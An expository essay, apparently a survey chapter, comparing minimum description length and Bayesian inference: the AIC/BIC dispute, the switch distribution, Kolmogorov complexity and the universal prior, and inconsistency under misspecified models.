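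Static MDL can do even worse on log loss. Suppose a coin is fair, but we give equal prior weight to the hypotheses that it is fair and that it never lands heads. If the first toss is tails, the second hypothesis gives the shortest description, so static MDL assigns heads a probability of zero, and its expected loss on the next toss is infinite. Averaging the two hypotheses by their posterior weights gives heads a probability of 1/6, so the loss if heads comes up is only 2.58 bits. This is one reason Poland and Hutter measure squared error, which can't become infinite in a single step.

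The gap between the limits matters less for ordinary coins. Poland and Hutter consider a fair coin alongside N others with heads-probabilities of 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, approaching 1/2, all with equal weights. The total squared error in the predicted chance of heads is at least (N−4)/84, so it grows in proportion to 1/w. But the squared error after n tosses is only of the order of 1/n, so the total builds up very slowly and takes something like 2^N tosses to reach its full value. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* shows that the expected squared error after n tosses is at most proportional to K/n, where K is the number of bits that name the true coin. Poland and Hutter consider this tolerable in practice, but not the behaviour of the device that might switch to 0, where the error stays large for about 1/w steps.

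A later paper, *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009), proves a stronger result for selection. With enough data, the probabilities static MDL assigns to all future events, however distant, come uniformly close to the true ones. The same was already known for the Bayesian average.

### Is averaging a Bayesian privilege?

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of prediction with computer programs in the 1960s, objected to using a single description for prediction. His method keeps every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. Vitányi and Li show that predicting from the shortest program alone is not equivalent to Solomonoff's method, although the two agree on nearly all data.

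The objection is a good one against two-part codes, but it applies to selecting one hypothesis instead of averaging over them. It doesn't separate MDL from Bayesian inference, because people on both sides of that debate do each. A Bayesian mixture is one of modern MDL's universal codes, and Grünwald and Roos point out that any universal distribution can supply predictions by conditioning on the data so far. With a mixture, MDL therefore makes the same predictions as Bayesian inference. A Bayesian who keeps only the MAP hypothesis has the problem Solomonoff described.

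Averaging over hypotheses often takes a lot of computation, which is why selecting one is still common. Poland and Hutter note that training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, then using only the trained network, is an approximate form of static MDL.

### AIC against BIC

Averaging over models has a weakness of its own, which came to light in an old dispute about model selection. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) chooses the model with the smallest

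−ln p(x|θ̂) + k,

which is BIC with a penalty of k in place of (k/2) ln n. From eight observations onwards BIC's penalty is the heavier one, and at a thousand observations it charges 3.45 nats per parameter to AIC's 1.

BIC is usually *consistent*, meaning that if one of the models contains the true distribution, the probability of selecting that model approaches one as data accumulate. AIC is often not consistent. For example, in a standard comparison it includes a useless extra parameter whenever that parameter improves the fit by more than 1 nat, which happens about 16 per cent of the time, however many observations there are.

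AIC tends to have the advantage in prediction when no model contains the truth but larger models come ever closer to it. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) gives the example of estimating a smooth density on the interval from 0 to 1 with a histogram of equal bins. Too few bins blur the curve, and too many leave each bin with hardly any data. A good number of bins grows as the cube root of n, so it is about ten for a thousand observations and a hundred for a million. With that choice, the total extra log loss over all n predictions grows in proportion to n^(1/3), which is the best possible rate in the worst case. Earlier work suggests that for the Bayesian average over all numbers of bins, it grows as n^(1/3) × (log n)^(2/3). The paper does not prove that rate, but in its experiments the Bayesian average predicted significantly worse than the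 alternative it proposes.

Always setting the number of bins by the cube root of n would be a poor remedy. If the density is flat, one bin is correct, but the rule keeps adding bins as n grows.

Sober suggested in 2004 that perhaps no method can combine the strengths of the two criteria, since one aims at prediction and the other at finding the true model. Van Erven and colleagues instead looked for the reason Bayesian methods fall behind, and found it by comparing two models of Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One predicts each character from the character before it, and the other uses the two characters before it. The two-character model has many more probabilities to learn, so it predicts worse for roughly the first 100,000 characters and falls about 40,000 bits behind. It then predicts better, but doesn't make up the deficit until about character 310,000.

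The Bayesian average weights each model by how well it has predicted all the data so far. A lead of 40,000 bits means posterior odds of 2^40,000 to 1, so the average's predictions stay close to the one-character model's for some 210,000 characters after the other model has started predicting better. Van Erven and colleagues call this the *catch-up phenomenon*. With histograms, it happens again each time the data justify more bins.

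The average does nearly as well as the best single model. Its total loss exceeds that model's by at most −log₂ of the model's prior weight. But no single model forecasts best throughout the novel, and a forecaster who switched models at the right moment would save about 40,000 bits.

### A prior over switching times

One remedy comes from the prequential view. In 1992 Dawid proposed choosing the model that predicts best at the current sample size, and pointed out that the best-predicting model changes as data accumulate. Van Erven and colleagues treat every possible schedule of changes as a hypothesis, such as "use model 1 up to character 100,000, then model 2". Each schedule assigns a probability to the data, and the *switch distribution* is the average of these probabilities under a prior on schedules. It is a Bayesian mixture over sequences of models instead of over single models.

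One simple prior gives schedules with 1, 2, 3, … models probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, gives model k probability 1/(k(k+1)), and gives a switch at item t probability 1/(t(t+1)). Naming the schedule for Wilde's novel then takes 2 bits for the number of models, 1 bit for model 1, 2.6 bits for model 2 and 33.2 bits for the time of the switch. The total is about 39 bits, and using the schedule saves about 40,000. Nobody has to know in advance when to switch, because the mixture's code length is at most 39 bits more than that of the best such schedule, whatever the data are.

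The switch distribution gives half its prior weight to schedules with only one model, so it never loses more than one bit to the ordinary Bayesian average, even when no switch helps. An algorithm similar to those for tracking the best of several experts computes the distribution in time proportional to the number of items times the number of models.

Van Erven and colleagues prove that the method selects the true model in the long run if the list contains it, under conditions slightly stronger than those for ordinary Bayesian model selection. Like the Bayesian result, this one may fail for a set of parameter values with prior probability zero. They also prove that the method's cumulative loss in the histogram problem grows at the optimal rate, n^(1/3), up to a constant factor. For regression, their proof covers only special cases. The method as they define it doesn't suit problems where the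 number of models grows exponentially with the sample size, such as choosing a subset of many variables.

This seems to conflict with a 2005 theorem by Yuhong Yang, which shows that in some linear regression problems no method can be both consistent and optimal in its worst-case rate. The setups differ in detail, but van Erven and colleagues suspect that the important difference is how they measure error. Yang considers the error at each sample size separately, with the truth chosen to make that error as large as possible. Van Erven and colleagues fix one truth for the whole run and add up the errors, so the truth cannot be changed to suit each sample size. If they are right, the switch distribution settles the dispute for cumulative prediction but not for error measured Yang's way. Grünwald and Roos cautiously describe the method as combining "almost the best of AIC and BIC".

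Some Bayesians objected that anyone whose beliefs match the ordinary average should bet heavily against the catch-up phenomenon. If data are drawn from one distribution, the probability that a code based on another will be at least k bits shorter is at most 2^(−k). Under the ordinary average, a saving of 40,000 bits therefore has probability at most 2^(−40,000). Since the saving happened, these critics conclude that the beliefs were wrong, and they recommend finding better models and priors instead of switching between bad ones. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are worth having, but reply that people work with wrong models all the time and that a "hurried practitioner" would do well to get the best predictions out of the ones at hand.

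A Bayesian can also accept the switch distribution. A prior that first picks a model and then its parameters gives probability one to the truth lying inside some model on the list, which is wrong when the true density is smooth and the models are histograms. Van Erven and colleagues say that the switch distribution can be seen as a special prior for truths outside the list, and that their results then agree completely with the Bayesian view. The switching times in this prior describe when there is enough data for a larger model to predict better than a smaller one, not changes in the source, which can stay the same throughout.

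## Shortest programs and the universal prior

Every code so far has started from something a person chose in advance, such as a list of coins, a family of distributions or a prior over switching times. Kolmogorov complexity replaces these choices with a general-purpose computer, and any program that prints the data counts as a description.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that does this when given y as input. The programs have to form a prefix code, so the computer can detect where each one ends. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over all strings x is therefore at most 1.

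A program that prints n zeros needs a fixed instruction and the number n. For n = 1,000, n has ten binary digits. The program must also indicate where n ends, which it can do by first giving the number of digits, ten, or 1010 in binary. Writing each of these four digits twice, but making the last pair unequal to mark the end of the length, takes eight bits. The total is 18 bits plus the fixed instruction, and for general n it is about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n.

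The shortest program for a string depends on the programming language. But a program written in language A also works in language B if we put an interpreter for A, written in B, in front of it. If the interpreter is c bits long, then K, the length of the shortest program, is at most c bits greater in B than in A for every string. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each found this *invariance theorem* in the 1960s.

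### The universal prior

Suppose a universal computer, which can run any program, reads its input from fair coin tosses. The chance of tossing a particular program of l bits is 2^(−l). The *universal prior* m(x) is the chance that the computer prints x and halts, which is the sum of 2^(−l) over all programs that do so. Hutter's guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* presents a version of this definition for unending sequences as a compromise between Occam's razor and Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts.

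The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to the sum. By the *coding theorem*, all the others together raise the total by no more than a constant factor:

−log₂ m(x) = K(x), up to a constant that doesn't depend on x.

Suppose 2^30 programs of 100 bits each print the same string. Together they give it a prior of at least 2^(−70), so by the coding theorem a single program of about 70 bits also prints it.

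The prior is universal in the sense of the earlier section on universal codes. For any computable distribution P, m assigns each x at least about 2^(−K(P)) times the probability that P assigns it, where K(P) is the length of the shortest program that computes P. A code based on m is therefore at most about K(P) bits longer than the code based on P. Those extra bits are enough to describe P before using its code.

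The link is looser for infinite sequences. Gács showed that the shortest program and the sum over all programs don't always agree up to a constant there, disproving a conjecture of Levin's. Vitányi and Li explain that the gap can grow without limit, but extremely slowly, and that it stays bounded on random sequences. This is why predicting from the shortest program differs from Solomonoff's weighted average only on rare data.

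### Ideal MDL

Vitányi and Li define *ideal MDL* as choosing the hypothesis H that minimises

K(H) + K(D|H),

and taking the simpler one in a tie. Compared with the ordinary score, −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D|H), this makes two substitutions. Replacing the first term with K(H) amounts to adopting the universal prior, which a Bayesian is free to do. The second substitution is different, because the hypothesis itself fixes the probability of the data. A fair coin gives 1,000 zeros a probability of 2^(−1,000), however easy they are to describe.

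The table compares a fair coin with a coin that always shows 0, after 1,000 tosses that all came up 0. It leaves out constants that don't grow with the number of tosses.

| Score | Fair coin | Coin that always shows 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes with equal priors | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bayes with the universal prior | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ideal MDL | about 18 | about 18 |

Both Bayesian scores overwhelmingly favour the second coin. Ideal MDL scores the two coins equally because the shortest program that prints the zeros ignores the hypothesis. The program needs 18 bits even for the second coin because it must contain the number of zeros, while the probabilities take the number of tosses as given. Vitányi and Li work through a nearly identical case, with a fair coin against a biased one, and say that the tie "intuitively seems incorrect".

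Ideal MDL has trivial solutions for any data. An empty hypothesis takes no bits to describe and leaves the data to be described in K(D) bits. A hypothesis that repeats the data takes K(D) bits and leaves nothing to describe. No hypothesis can have a total below K(D) by more than a constant, so both are always within a constant of the best. *Hypothesis Identification by Minimum Description Length*, a section of Li and Vitányi's 1997 textbook, calls this result absurd in general and looks for a condition that rules it out.

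### The Fundamental Inequality

The condition is that the data look random given the hypothesis, which roughly means that no program describes the data in noticeably fewer bits than the code based on the hypothesis. The idea comes from Per Martin-Löf, who defined a random object as one that passes every statistical test a computer could carry out. A thousand zeros fail this condition for a fair coin, because a short program describes them in over 900 fewer bits than the fair-coin code, but they are typical of a coin that always shows 0.

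The hypothesis also has to look random relative to the prior, so that −log₂ P(H) is no longer than the shortest description of H. If both conditions hold, Vitányi and Li's *Fundamental Inequality* follows:

K(D|H) + K(H) − α ≤ −log₂ P(D|H) − log₂ P(H) ≤ K(D|H) + K(H).

The term α is the number of bits needed to describe the prior and the distribution that H defines over data. The left half holds even without randomness, because a program can describe a distribution and then use the corresponding code. The right half depends on the two conditions, because it would fail for a string with an unexpectedly short program, such as the string of zeros.

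Data generated by a hypothesis nearly always satisfy the condition. If we allow a shortfall of log₂ n bits, strings of length n meet it with probability greater than 1 − 1/n, which is more than 99.9 per cent for 1,000 tosses. Under the universal prior, every hypothesis counts as random, so only the condition on the data remains. Vitányi and Li conclude that, with high probability, ideal MDL is Bayes' rule with the universal prior, limited to hypotheses under which the data look random.

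The agreement is approximate. Among the hypotheses that meet both conditions, the one ideal MDL selects has a posterior probability at least 2^(−α) times the highest. With an α of ten bits, the Bayesian's choice could be about a thousand times more probable. For a complicated hypothesis, α can be as large as K(H), and then the result guarantees very little.

### Which Bayesians overfit?

In their introduction, Vitányi and Li write that their analysis gives evidence of why Bayesian inference is prone to overfitting in practice while MDL isn't, but they offer no theorem or experiment about overfitting. The claim can't be true for every prior, because they show that ideal MDL is nearly always a form of Bayesian inference. It makes sense for priors that don't favour hypotheses with short descriptions.

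Suppose every hypothesis is a string of n bits and all are equally probable. The prior then assigns each one a code length of n bits, even the string of n zeros, which a very short program can print. The prior term is the same for every hypothesis, so the most probable hypothesis is the one that fits the data best.

For example, suppose that 19 of 20 points lie exactly on a quadratic, and that we state every coefficient and coordinate to 10 bits. A polynomial of degree 19 passes through all 20 points. If we give equal probability to every possible list of 20 coefficients, both polynomials take 200 bits to describe, and we choose the one of degree 19 because the quadratic needs another 20 bits for the point it misses. If we count only the coefficients that each polynomial uses, the quadratic takes 30 bits, plus 20 for the missed point, while the polynomial of degree 19 still takes 200. This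 is Vitányi and Li's calculation, apart from a few bits for stating the degree. A Bayesian whose prior halves with each extra bit of description would also choose the quadratic.

A Bayesian doesn't need the universal prior to avoid overfitting, either. Comparing polynomial degrees by marginal likelihood penalises the more flexible polynomials even if the prior within each degree is flat, as in MacKay's comparison of "add 4" with a cubic formula. Overfitting occurs when a Bayesian gives every hypothesis, simple or complicated, the same prior probability and picks the one that fits best.

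In ideal MDL, minimizing description length isn't enough to prevent overfitting. The textbook considers points sampled from a quadratic with normally distributed measurement errors. A polynomial that passes through every point takes many bits to describe, but the data then take few more, so the total is close to K(D), which is nearly the minimum. The randomness condition excludes this polynomial because normal errors would almost never be zero at every point. However, the condition can't be applied strictly, because a computer can discover that data aren't random by finding a short program for them, but it can't confirm that no such program exists.

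The condition can also exclude the true hypothesis. If a fair coin happens to land tails every time, ideal MDL will favour the hypothesis that it can only land tails, and Vitányi and Li acknowledge that it would choose the "false simple" hypothesis in such cases. Someone who knows that only one coin in 10,000 has two tails should still bet on a fair coin after ten tails in a row, at odds of nearly 10 to 1, but K(H) doesn't depend on how many such coins there are.

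### Choosing a language is choosing a prior

Vitányi and Li call the universal prior an objective form of Occam's razor, because changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant. But that constant can be arbitrarily large. Take any language and any hypothesis, and define a new language in which the one-digit program 0 prints that hypothesis, and 1 followed by a program from the old language does what that program did. The new language is just as general. The shortest program for every other hypothesis grows by at most one bit, while the chosen hypothesis now has a one-bit program and a prior of at least 1/2.

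Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that the phrase "up to a constant" is "not innocuous". For two fixed languages, the complexities per symbol converge as a string grows, but for a fixed string, the difference between its complexities in two languages "can be literally anything", depending on the languages. Grünwald similarly notes that ideal MDL's choice may depend on arbitrary details of syntax when samples are small. A 10,000-bit interpreter won't change the ranking of two hypotheses whose total code lengths differ by a million bits, but it could easily change the ranking in an experiment with a hundred tosses.

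The language can be translated exactly into a prior. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) relies on a theorem, proved by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter in 2013, that two ways of defining a predictor give exactly the same set of predictors. The first feeds random bits to a universal machine and uses the distribution of its output. The second takes a weighted average over every source whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, with weights that can also be approximated from below. A universal machine reads a code specifying which source to imitate, and the probability of generating that code at random is the source's weight. Conversely, given the weights, one can build a universal machine that matches them. Wallace had noticed the analogy between languages and priors before the theorem made it exact.

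Solomonoff changed his mind about the prior's dependence on the choice of machine. He was inspired by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had tried to determine by logic alone how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Solomonoff long regarded the dependence as a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but in his later work he accepted the choice as subjective prior information. Sterkenburg also cites a 2010 attempt by Müller to define algorithmic probability without reference to any machine. Müller concluded that nobody can remove the dependence completely.

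Universal priors need not be defined in a way that favors short programs. Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter notes that the random bits need not come from a fair coin. If heads came up nine times in ten, a program's weight would depend on which bits it contains as well as its length, and a long program made up mostly of heads could outweigh a much shorter one. Varying the machine would still give the same set of universal priors as a fair coin does.

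### What a computer can't find

No program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program would describe the string in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction. We can only find upper bounds on K(x). To do so, we run more and more programs for longer and longer and record the shortest that has printed x so far, though a shorter one that prints x may still be running.

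A similar obstacle applies to prediction, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued against Carnap in 1963. For any computable method of predicting the next binary digit, we can construct a sequence in which every digit is one to which the method gave a probability of 1/2 or less. A computer can generate this sequence, so it follows a regular rule, but the method loses at least one bit on every digit. Therefore, no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Solomonoff's predictor does learn them all, but no computer can run it.

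The universal prior is uncomputable, and it depends on the choice of universal machine. A common response to the first problem is to use computable approximations, and a common response to the second is that different universal priors converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) argues that nobody can rely on both responses, because two computable approximations need not converge on each other. Anyone who uses approximations therefore loses the convergence response, and keeping that response requires a method that can't be computed.

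Solomonoff proposed that algorithmic probability could at least be a "gold standard" for practical systems. Sterkenburg objects that this standard is too easy to meet, because any computable method counts as an approximation to the ideal under some choice of universal machine and limit on running time. Advice to approximate the ideal more closely therefore favours no method until someone has argued for a particular machine. He applies this objection to a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues, who studied the functions that a neural network computes when its weights are random. They found that a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its length under Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens files by exploiting repetition, and saw a resemblance to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg finds the pattern interesting, but thinks that treating one compressor as a stand-in for the universal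 prior explains little, and that it is more useful to ask which kinds of data suit a preference for compressible functions.

Practical MDL avoids the problem by using codes that are weak enough for us to find the shortest description. A code based on polynomials can compress any data that lie near a polynomial. It will miss other regularities, but as Grünwald observes, no automated method could find every regularity.

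### Occam's razor as a belief and as a strategy

Some writers have taken Solomonoff's results as a proof that preferring simplicity leads to the truth. They argue that predictors based on a universal machine favour strings with short descriptions and converge on the true probabilities whenever the source is computable.

Sterkenburg (2016) uses the theorem about machines and priors to find the gap. Any Bayesian average converges on the truth if it gives the true source positive weight, and a universal predictor gives positive weight to every computable source. It would still converge if we swapped the weights of the thousand simplest sources with those of a thousand very complicated ones. Only the speed would change, because the limit on a Bayesian average's total extra loss depends on the weight of the true source. A preference for simple sources therefore helps if the true source is simple,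 which is what the argument was supposed to establish. In his thesis, *Universal prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) also doubts that compressibility is a good definition of simplicity. Compressibility is always relative to a code, just as high probability is relative to a distribution.

The computer scientists Geoffrey Webb and Pedro Domingos criticised Occam's razor in the 1990s, and Grünwald answers two objections associated with them. The first is that the razor is arbitrary, because a different code can make a complicated model simple. He replies that modern MDL restricts the choice of code. For a given family of distributions, normalised maximum likelihood fixes the code, and the result doesn't depend on the parameterisation. This is a good answer for a short list of families with finite complexity. It is incomplete when the complexity is infinite, because someone then has to choose a luckiness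 function. It also doesn't help with the universal prior, which Grünwald himself notes depends on syntax.

The second objection is that Occam's razor is false. Webb asked, "What good are simple models of a complex world?" Grünwald replies that MDL recommends a small-sample strategy, which can be clever or stupid but not false, and makes no claim that simple models are more likely to be true.

His example is a curve that no polynomial matches exactly, y = eˣ for x between −1 and 1, measured with random errors. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the points are evenly spaced, and each coefficient takes ½ log₂ n bits to encode, where n is the number of points. With 20 points, adding a cubic term to a quadratic shortens the code for the data by about 1.7 bits on average but takes 2.2 bits to encode, so MDL will usually keep the quadratic. With 100 points, the cubic term shortens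 the code for the data by about 5.8 bits and takes 3.3, so MDL will usually choose the cubic. The degree keeps rising as data accumulate, and the fitted curve approaches eˣ.

Grünwald adds that mistakes in the two directions aren't equally serious. The best-fitting curve in a small family will probably predict new data about as well as it fitted the old, so we can tell from its errors roughly how bad it is. The best-fitting curve in a very large family may match a small sample perfectly and then predict terribly.

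This supports preferring small families when samples are small, but it doesn't determine which families to try first. Someone fitting a month of hourly tide heights would do far better to start with sine waves than with polynomials. Either order gives a valid code, and the reason to start with sine waves comes from what people already know about tides.

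## Priors as beliefs, priors as codes, and models known to be wrong

Someone who fits a few sine waves to tide heights knows the model is false, because wind and air pressure also move the water. Such models are common. Some spam filters treat the words of an email as independent, and econometricians fit straight lines to relationships that nobody expects to be straight. If a prior probability is the probability that a hypothesis is true, every hypothesis in such a model should get a prior of zero.

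### Models without a truth

Rissanen avoided the problem by not assuming a true distribution. In a 1989 book that Grünwald quotes, he wrote that deductions from such an assumption may be "entertaining but quite irrelevant" to learning something useful from the data. He regarded a model as a language for describing data, and each hypothesis in it as a summary of some regularity, much like an average. For example, about four in five digits of Grünwald's third string are 0s, whether or not a biased coin produced them.

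Most statisticians use "noise" to mean random variation in the process that produced the data, but Rissanen uses it to mean the number of bits still needed to encode the data with a given model. The digits of π are pure noise under a coin model, but a short program can print them. Nobody can rule out that some other model would compress data that now look noisy.

A prior is then a tool for getting short codes, and MDL's rule is to choose the one that minimises the worst-case regret. Grünwald notes that Bayesian statistics has no comparable rule. A Bayesian therefore has more freedom in choosing a prior, but MDL allows a wider range of codes, including ones such as NML that may not come from any prior.

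For a strict Bayesian, priors that add up to one over a list of hypotheses express certainty that the truth is on the list, so, as Grünwald points out, a strict Bayesian would never use a model known to be false. Yet Bayesian methods often work well with such models, and he thinks interpreting priors as beliefs doesn't clearly explain why. Interpreting code length as a measure of prediction explains it better, because a false model with a high posterior has predicted the data well, one item at a time, compared with its rivals.

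### Bayesian replies

One reply goes back to the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti, who held that probabilities express opinions about things people can observe, such as coin tosses. He proved that if someone's probability for a sequence of tosses never depends on the order of the results, however long the sequence, then it equals a weighted average of the probabilities given by coins with different biases θ. The weights act as a prior on θ, but they only summarise opinions about tosses. A uniform prior, for instance, amounts to the opinion that after h heads in m tosses, the chance of another head is (h+1)/(m+2). Someone can hold this opinion without believing that a true θ exists. Grünwald accepts that versions of Bayesianism like de Finetti's avoid the conceptual problem.

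De Finetti's interpretation is close to the predictive interpretation of MDL, but it still requires people to believe their own forecasts. Someone who assumes constant noise while knowing that it varies issues forecasts they don't believe.

A second reply justifies the posterior as the solution to an optimisation problem. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, traces the clearest version to a 2016 paper by Bissiri and colleagues. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of q from p is the average number of extra nats needed to encode draws from q with the code for p. Among all distributions q over the parameters, the ordinary posterior is the one that minimises

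(average of −ln p(data | θ) over q) + (KL divergence of q from the prior).

The first term measures misfit to the data, and the second measures distance from the prior. Neither refers to a true θ, so the posterior is still sensible for anyone who accepts this way of weighing the two.

Under certain conditions, the posterior of a false model concentrates, as data accumulate, on the member with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution that generated the data. That member also gives such data the shortest average code length, so in these cases Bayesians and MDL users end up with the same false hypothesis.

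### When one of the hypotheses is true

Rissanen did not assume a true distribution, but MDL researchers still check that their methods are consistent, meaning that with enough data they come close to the true hypothesis whenever it is among the candidates. Grünwald treats consistency as a sanity check, not as a design principle. A method that fails in this ideal case is unlikely to give sensible results when no hypothesis is true.

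If the true hypothesis is on a countable list, the Bayesian posterior concentrates on it as data accumulate. But in 1986 the statisticians Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed that with uncountably many hypotheses, the posterior can concentrate around a false one even when the true one is among them.

Requiring a universal code protects MDL users against such cases. Suppose the prior gives a total weight of w to hypotheses that need at most ε extra bits per item to encode data from the true distribution. On average, the Bayesian mixture then needs at most nε + log₂(1/w) extra bits for n items. A weight of one in a million adds only about 20 bits, or 0.002 bits per item over 10,000 items. If w is positive for every ε, however small, the extra bits per item shrink to zero and the mixture is a universal code. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification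 under misspecification*, cite Andrew Barron's finding that the Diaconis–Freedman examples need priors with extremely little weight near the truth. Such priors don't compress the data, so an MDL user would reject them.

Barron and Thomas Cover proved the classic result for two-part codes in 1991. If a countable list of hypotheses contains the truth and the codewords for the hypotheses don't change with the sample size, choosing the shortest two-part description leads to the truth under very weak conditions. The choice of codebook then affects only how fast this happens.

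A Bayesian can get the same protection without thinking in terms of codes, by choosing a prior that gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of every candidate. The MDL guarantee is also partly a matter of definition. Wallace and Dowe described a two-part code that behaves badly in a simple one-parameter problem, and Grünwald and Langford replied that either the code isn't universal, and so isn't MDL, or it must be consistent in the end.

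Universality also gives stronger guarantees for prediction than for the choice of hypothesis. In an example of Barron's, the prior puts substantial weight near the truth, but the posterior still fails to concentrate there. In 2000, Csiszár and Shields found a case in which model selection with either NML or Bayesian codes picks the wrong model, even though the true one is among the candidates.

### A bad classifier that wins by luck

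If none of the candidate models is true, both MDL and Bayesian inference can fail however much data they have. Grünwald and Langford prove this for predicting a yes-or-no label from an infinite list of yes-or-no features, where each classifier uses the value of one feature as its prediction. One classifier is good, with an error rate of 20 per cent.

The other classifiers are all equally bad. In one version of the construction, 70 per cent of examples are hard, and each bad classifier guesses on these by an independent coin toss. The other 30 per cent are easy, and every bad classifier gets them right, so each is wrong 35 per cent of the time.

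Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so the authors convert each classifier into a probability model by assuming that its error rate θ is the same for every example. They described the problem to three Bayesians, who all proposed this conversion. Two-part MDL then adds the number of bits needed to identify a classifier to the number needed to encode the labels given its predictions.

With 10,000 examples, about 7,000 are hard. A bad classifier guesses all of these correctly with probability 2^(−7,000), so we expect about one of the first 2^7,000 bad classifiers to make no errors. Naming it takes about 7,000 bits. The table leaves out small terms that come to a few dozen bits.

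| | Good classifier | Lucky bad classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 10,000 examples | 2,000 | 0 |
| Bits to name it | a few | 7,000 |
| Bits for the labels | 7,219 | 0 |
| Total bits | about 7,219 | about 7,000 |
| Error rate on new examples | 20% | 35% |

Both totals grow in proportion to the sample, so the gap between them widens with more data. Each time, a different bad classifier happens to fit the data well. When the good classifier is wrong 20 per cent of the time, MDL or MAP can end up with an error rate as high as 36.1 per cent.

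The model is false because it assumes a constant error rate. On an easy example all the bad classifiers are right, so anyone looking at all the features could be nearly certain of the label, but no distribution in the model uses more than one feature. The failure also depends on a prior that falls off slowly, so that naming the k-th classifier takes only about log₂ k bits. MDL recommends this kind of code for a list with no natural grouping. Priors that fall off as a higher power of k make the possible gap smaller but don't remove it.

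Averaging over all classifiers doesn't solve the problem. In a modified construction, Grünwald and Langford prove that the full Bayesian classifier can have an error rate of nearly 25.9 per cent when the best classifier's is 20, and they suspect that the true limit is as bad as for MDL. They also prove that the Bayesian classifier's error rate is at most about H(μ), where μ is the best classifier's error rate and H(μ) is the entropy of a coin with that bias. When μ is 5 per cent, this bound is 29 per cent. Each time the Bayesian average misclassifies an example, it has given the correct label a probability of 1/2 or less, so encoding that label takes at least one bit. The labels of all n examples take at most about n × H(μ) bits in total, so at most about that many can be misclassified.

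Another rule succeeds with the same prior P. It chooses the classifier with the smallest

(error rate on the sample) + √[(ln(1/P) + ln n) / 2n].

In the example, the good classifier scores about 0.22 and the lucky one 0.49. This rule limits the error rate on new examples directly, while MDL and Bayes measure code length in bits and rely on a short code being a sign of few errors.

That link can fail in very small problems too. Grünwald and Langford consider three classifiers. Each time, one chosen at random is certain to be right, and the other two give the same answer as each other, which is right half the time. Each classifier is wrong a third of the time, and encoding the labels with any one of them takes 0.92 bits per label. Mixing all three reduces this to 0.79 bits, but the mixture follows the majority, which is wrong half the time. Enlarging a model to include all mixtures of its members,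 which is one way to restore consistency, would make the classifications worse here.

The authors agree that their infinite example is unlikely to arise in practice. Models that allow a separate error rate in each region, such as decision trees with an error rate for each leaf, avoid the failure but may need much more data. Whether MML fails in the same way is an open question.

### A regression that compresses too well

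Grünwald and van Ommen (2014; shorter journal version 2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same failure in ordinary regression. In their main experiment, the outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four input variables, plus normal noise with variance 1/40. The candidate models use the first p variables, with p from 0 to 50 or from 0 to 100. In the misspecified version, about half the points, chosen by coin toss, have every input and the outcome set to 0. The remaining points have twice the noise variance, so the overall noise variance is unchanged.

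The points at zero lie exactly on the correct regression surface, but they violate the models' assumption that the noise is the same everywhere.

With the original data, Bayesian averaging predicted very well, and adding 50 useless variables made no difference. With the altered data and up to 50 variables, its squared error, averaged over 30 runs, was about three times the lowest possible until around 100 observations. It also gave most of its weight to models with far too many variables and overestimated its accuracy. It eventually recovered, but more slowly with up to 100 variables, which suggests that with infinitely many it might never recover. AIC, BIC and cross-validation also had severe problems with these data. In a related example with polynomials, Bayesian averaging did well once the points at zero were removed.

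Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to a violation of the *no-hypercompression inequality*, the limit that critics of the switch distribution relied on. If P generated the data, the code for another distribution Q is at least k bits shorter than the code for P with probability at most 2^(−k). This holds because the average of Q(x)/P(x) over data drawn from P is the sum of P(x) × Q(x)/P(x), which is at most 1. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches 2^k, the ratio that corresponds to saving k bits, with probability at most 2^(−k).

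The proof averages over P, so the limit does not apply when the data come from a different distribution. Suppose a model contains only two coins, with heads-probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the real coin is fair. A code based on either coin in the model uses an average of 1.32 bits per toss, but a code based on an even mixture of the two uses only 1 bit, because the mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2.

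Something similar happened in the regression. When many coefficients are uncertain, predictions get broader as the input moves away from zero, so averaging over large models gives sharp forecasts at zero and broad ones elsewhere. The real noise has that pattern, but no single model can represent it. If a forecaster had the correct regression line and used a quarter of the best model's variance at zero and twice its variance elsewhere, they would save about 0.6 bits per point compared with that model.

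In one run, after about 90 observations, the Bayesian forecasts had beaten the best distribution in the model by more than 30 nats. If the model and prior had been right, the probability of this would have been below e^(−30), or less than one in ten trillion. The compression was real because the noise was smaller at zero, but Bayesian averaging achieved it with regression lines that were badly wrong elsewhere.

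### Raising the likelihood to a power

The repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, called the *learning rate*, before applying Bayes' rule:

generalised posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η.

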